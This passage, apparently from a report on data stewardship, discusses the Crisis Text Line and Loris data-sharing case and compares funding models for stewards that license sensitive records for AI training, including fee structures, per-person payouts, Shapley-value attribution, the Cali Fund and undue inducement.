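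Some directors saw Loris as a way to reduce the charity's financial risk, since it might pay dividends or the charity could sell its shares. boyd voted for it in the hope that if more people learned the counsellors' skills, fewer would need a crisis line. "Knowing what I know now, I would not have," boyd wrote. In the post, boyd explains the reasons for the vote more fully than why it was a mistake, but admits that the charity had not told people enough about how it used their data. As chair in 2020, boyd also chose to deal with serious complaints from staff before reconsidering the contract. The charity suspended data sharing but left the agreement in place until the outcry.

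### What has happened since

Trujillo says the charity cut all ties with Loris in 2022 and required it to return or delete the data. Neither that account nor the 2022 announcement mentions the models trained on the data. The analytics company Contentsquare completed its purchase of Loris in October 2025 (Contentsquare, 2025). Loris had told Politico that its AI had since "evolved" to include data from businesses, but it isn't publicly known whether the software still contains anything learned from the helpline. The charity presumably received nothing from the sale. Crisis Text Line's *Financial Statements* (2022) list its shares in Loris at their face value of $53.

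Donations rose without help from Loris. The charity received $49.1 million in contributions in 2020, although a single donor supplied 62% of that year's income. A member of the Federal Communications Commission asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the charity's consent practices, but the FTC does not appear to have announced any action.

Crisis Text Line now puts a plain summary at the top of its privacy policy, and texters can have their conversations deleted by sending DELETE. But its *Privacy Policy* (2026) still allows the charity to share anonymised data with third parties "for any reason", and the charity cannot take back data it has already shared. Texters therefore have no written promise that it will not make another data-sharing arrangement like the one with Loris.

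In August, Crisis Text Line (2026) joined an effort by the non-profit Common Sense Media to write safety standards for AI products that young people use. It will contribute its expertise, and its announcement does not mention handing over conversations. A helpline can often share what it has learned without sharing the conversations themselves.

A steward that wants to avoid a situation like the Loris case should hold no shares in a company that trains on its records. Nobody who decides on access should work for such a company or own part of it. An outside committee should have to approve every commercial use. If the steward weakens a published promise, the change should apply only to records it collects afterwards.

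### How each source of income affects decisions

| Source | How it can distort decisions | What reduces the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | The funder may judge success by how much data the steward releases, and the steward may relax its rules when the grant ends | Grant terms that count a refusal as proper work, and a reserve |
| Member fees | The steward listens to members who can pay, and the poorest never join | Free membership for people in the records |
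| Access charges | Each approval brings in money and each refusal loses it | A charge for reviewing a proposal, due whatever the answer |
| Equity (shares in the developer) | The steward profits from uses that people in the records dislike, and a bad audit lowers the value of its own shares | Not holding any |
| Levies on a whole industry | Companies lobby over the rate, and governments may divert the money | An independent body that shares out the money |

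Levies best separate a steward's income from its decisions about who can use the data, but no small charity can impose one. Grants suit the first few years, though MIDATA and many other stewards have come to depend on them. Access charges are the most likely source of long-term income, and the timing of the developer's payment matters a great deal.

Suppose a steward reviews ten proposals a year and needs £60,000. If it charges £20,000 for each approval, it must approve at least three to cover its costs. If it instead charges £6,000 for each review, it earns £60,000 however many it approves. Some pressure to approve remains, because developers might stop applying to a steward that always refuses.

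A yearly licence fee creates a similar problem after training, because the steward loses the fee if it switches the model off. The company could pay the final year's costs in advance into an account that a solicitor holds. The steward should also limit how much of its income comes from one company. Driver's Seat had no other revenue if its board refused to sell data.

A charity can sometimes charge for something other than its records. Crisis Text Line could have asked technology companies to pay for each person they sent to the helpline. The companies might have refused or sent fewer people, but the charity would not have had to share any conversations.

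### What £200,000 is worth to 5,000 people

Here is an invented example. A charity runs hostels and holds case notes on 5,000 current and former residents. A company offers £200,000 to train a model that predicts who is likely to lose a tenancy, so that support workers can help sooner. The charity spends £20,000 on lawyers, £45,000 on finding and consulting residents, £35,000 on secure hosting, £25,000 on an audit and £25,000 on paying a residents' panel, which comes to £150,000. If it shares the rest equally, each person gets:

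(£200,000 − £150,000) / 5,000 = £10

If the costs overrun by 10%, the payment falls to £7. Tracing people, checking their identities and sending the money might cost another £4 per person. The charity would need a fee of £650,000 to pay everyone £100.

Even very large deals are worth little per person. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its users' posts. Reddit had about 73 million daily users at the end of 2023, so an equal split would have given each about 82 cents a year.

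The hostel charity may not have £50,000 to share. Its £150,000 covers only the first year. If checking the model costs £15,000 in each of the next four years, the charity will need another £60,000 and end up £10,000 short. It should set aside the money for later audits and retraining before it promises anyone a share, or negotiate a higher fee.

If it does have a surplus, it could use it in several ways:

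- Payment per person treats everyone alike and lets people spend the money as they choose. But £10 is hardly worth claiming, and a letter about it could reveal to a new partner that someone once lived in a hostel.
- A community fund could give 100 people £500 each towards a rent deposit. The other 4,900 would get nothing, so residents should help to write the rules.
- Free use of the model costs the company little, but people benefit only if the model works for them. A landlord could use the same prediction to turn a tenant away, so free use should be limited to the support workers.
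- Jobs and skills could mean training former residents to test the model and paying them for it. This helps few people, but they may keep the skills for life, and the charity gets better testers.
- A better service could mean an extra support worker for about a year. The charity would have to show that it was not using the money to replace spending it had already planned, and former residents would gain nothing.

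A fund that current and former residents control is probably the best use of £50,000, because £500 can enable someone to get a tenancy. If the surplus were £5 million, or £1,000 per person, the case for paying people directly would be much stronger.

### Why the charity can't easily pay by contribution

Paying people by how much their records improved the model may seem fairer. The simplest way to measure this is to train the model with and without one person's record and compare the results. If U(D) is the value of a model trained on all the records D, person i's contribution is U(D) − U(D₋ᵢ), where D₋ᵢ is D without her record.

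Paying people by how much value the model loses without their record underpays those whose records are similar. Suppose two sisters are the only people whose records show a rare pattern, and learning it adds £60 to the model's value. The model can learn the pattern from either record, so removing just one doesn't lower its value, and each sister receives £0.

The Shapley value, from game theory, corrects this by averaging a record's contribution over every order in which the records could join the collection. Whichever sister comes first adds £60 and the other adds nothing, so each gets £30. With n records, the formula is

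φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [U(S with i) − U(S)]

where S runs through every possible group of the other people and |S| is the size of the group. An exact calculation needs a trained model for every combination of records, or 2ⁿ models. That is already more than a million for 20 people, and nobody could do it for 5,000. Researchers estimate the value from samples, but one record usually changes a model so little that random differences between training runs can hide the effect.

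The answer also depends on the test used to measure the model's value. If most of the test cases are men, records that help predict men's outcomes will tend to earn more. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a dataset's value varies with the data the buyer already has, so the same case notes could be worth a lot to one company and almost nothing to another.

Even if the measurements were perfect, payments based on them would reward people for having unusual or well-documented misfortunes, and an unexpectedly large payment could reveal that someone's record was unusual. Equal shares, or grants based on need, avoid both problems.

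### Arrangements that pay people

Most training deals pay whoever holds the data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas looked at 24 major deals and found that only seven paid the people who had created the material. They relied on public announcements, company filings and the press, so their count misses private deals. HarperCollins licensed books for $5,000 each and gave the author half. Journalists at Le Monde get 25% of the revenue, which their union won for them. Authors can refuse permission for a whole book and unions can bargain for a whole newsroom, but a hostel resident whose file is one of 5,000 has no similar bargaining power.

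The TRANSFER Data Trust is a cooperative that shares money among artists. The artists formed it after their gallery dissolved in 2023 and returned its assets to them. Each studio keeps its own archive, linked to the others so that copies survive if one fails. Perry and colleagues report that the cooperative takes a commission on sales and redistributes it once a year, and that members vote every quarter on who looks after the shared system.

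The commission works because a sale has a price and a known artist, and the cooperative earns money when its members do. But if someone trained a model on the artists' work and sold access to it, a commission on sales of the originals would bring them nothing. Perry and colleagues warn that where nobody decides how to pay for looking after a shared collection, the work falls to whoever can afford to do it unpaid. The hostel charity should therefore count the panel's pay as a running cost, not as a benefit to residents.

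Karya, an Indian non-profit, comes closer to paying marginalised people for AI training data. It pays people in poor rural areas to record speech in their own languages. TIME reported in 2023 that Karya paid about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and promised speakers more whenever it resold their recordings. But Karya pays for new recordings, which speakers know are for AI when they make them. There seems to be no well-documented deal that paid patients, helpline callers or people in social work files for AI training on their existing records.

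### The Cali Fund

The UN's Cali Fund avoids having to measure each contribution by charging companies according to their size. It covers genetic sequence data from plants, animals and microbes, not from people. International rules already let countries ask for a share of the benefits when a company takes a physical sample. Companies could often avoid sharing benefits by downloading the sequence from a public database, where nobody could easily trace what a company owed each country for a given product.

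Governments agreed on the fund's rules in Cali, Colombia, in 2024 and launched it in February 2025. They ask large companies in industries that use such data, including medicines, cosmetics, plant breeding and related AI services, to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. A company with profits of $8 million and revenue of $100 million would pay $80,000 based on profit or $100,000 based on revenue. At least half of the fund is meant to support Indigenous peoples and local communities.

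The fund's main weakness is that payment is voluntary. Its first contribution, in November 2025, was $1,000 from a start-up called TierraViva AI. A similar levy on developers who train on health or social care records could pay for independent stewards without tying their income to approvals. Stewards also wouldn't have to work out what each record was worth. But governments would have to make the levy compulsory, and stewards can't count on that when planning next year's budget.

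### Payment as pressure on poor people

Some research ethicists worry that payment can be an undue inducement, an offer so attractive that people ignore risks they would otherwise take seriously. A hostel resident might accept £200 for the use of her file without thinking about who could later recognise her in it. As with votes in a cooperative, the poorest have the strongest reason to agree, so most of the training records could come from people who needed the money.

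The usual reply is that refusing to pay doesn't protect poor people. The company, the lawyers and the auditor all get paid, and it is hard to see why the person whose records are used should be the only one who isn't. A committee should reject a project if the risk is too high, whatever the payment, and paying more does not make an acceptable risk unacceptable. There is also some evidence against the idea that money makes people overlook risk. In a 2004 study by Scott Halpern and colleagues, patients with high blood pressure considered hypothetical drug trials. Higher payments made them more willing to take part, but did not make them give the risks less weight.

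The reply works less well for records than for drug trials. Someone who joins a trial takes most of the risk herself, but someone who sells access to her records also exposes the children, partners and neighbours described in them. Even if she judges her own risk correctly, she may still accept money for a risk that falls on those people.

A steward can keep most of the benefit of paying people while reducing the pressure on them to agree. The hostel charity's panel should decide whether the project is safe before it hears what the company would pay. If the panel approves the project, each resident should be able to keep her file out without losing her share of the money or her claim on the community fund. The company may object to paying people who refused, but if refusing costs a resident £200, the charity can't tell whether those who agreed did so freely.
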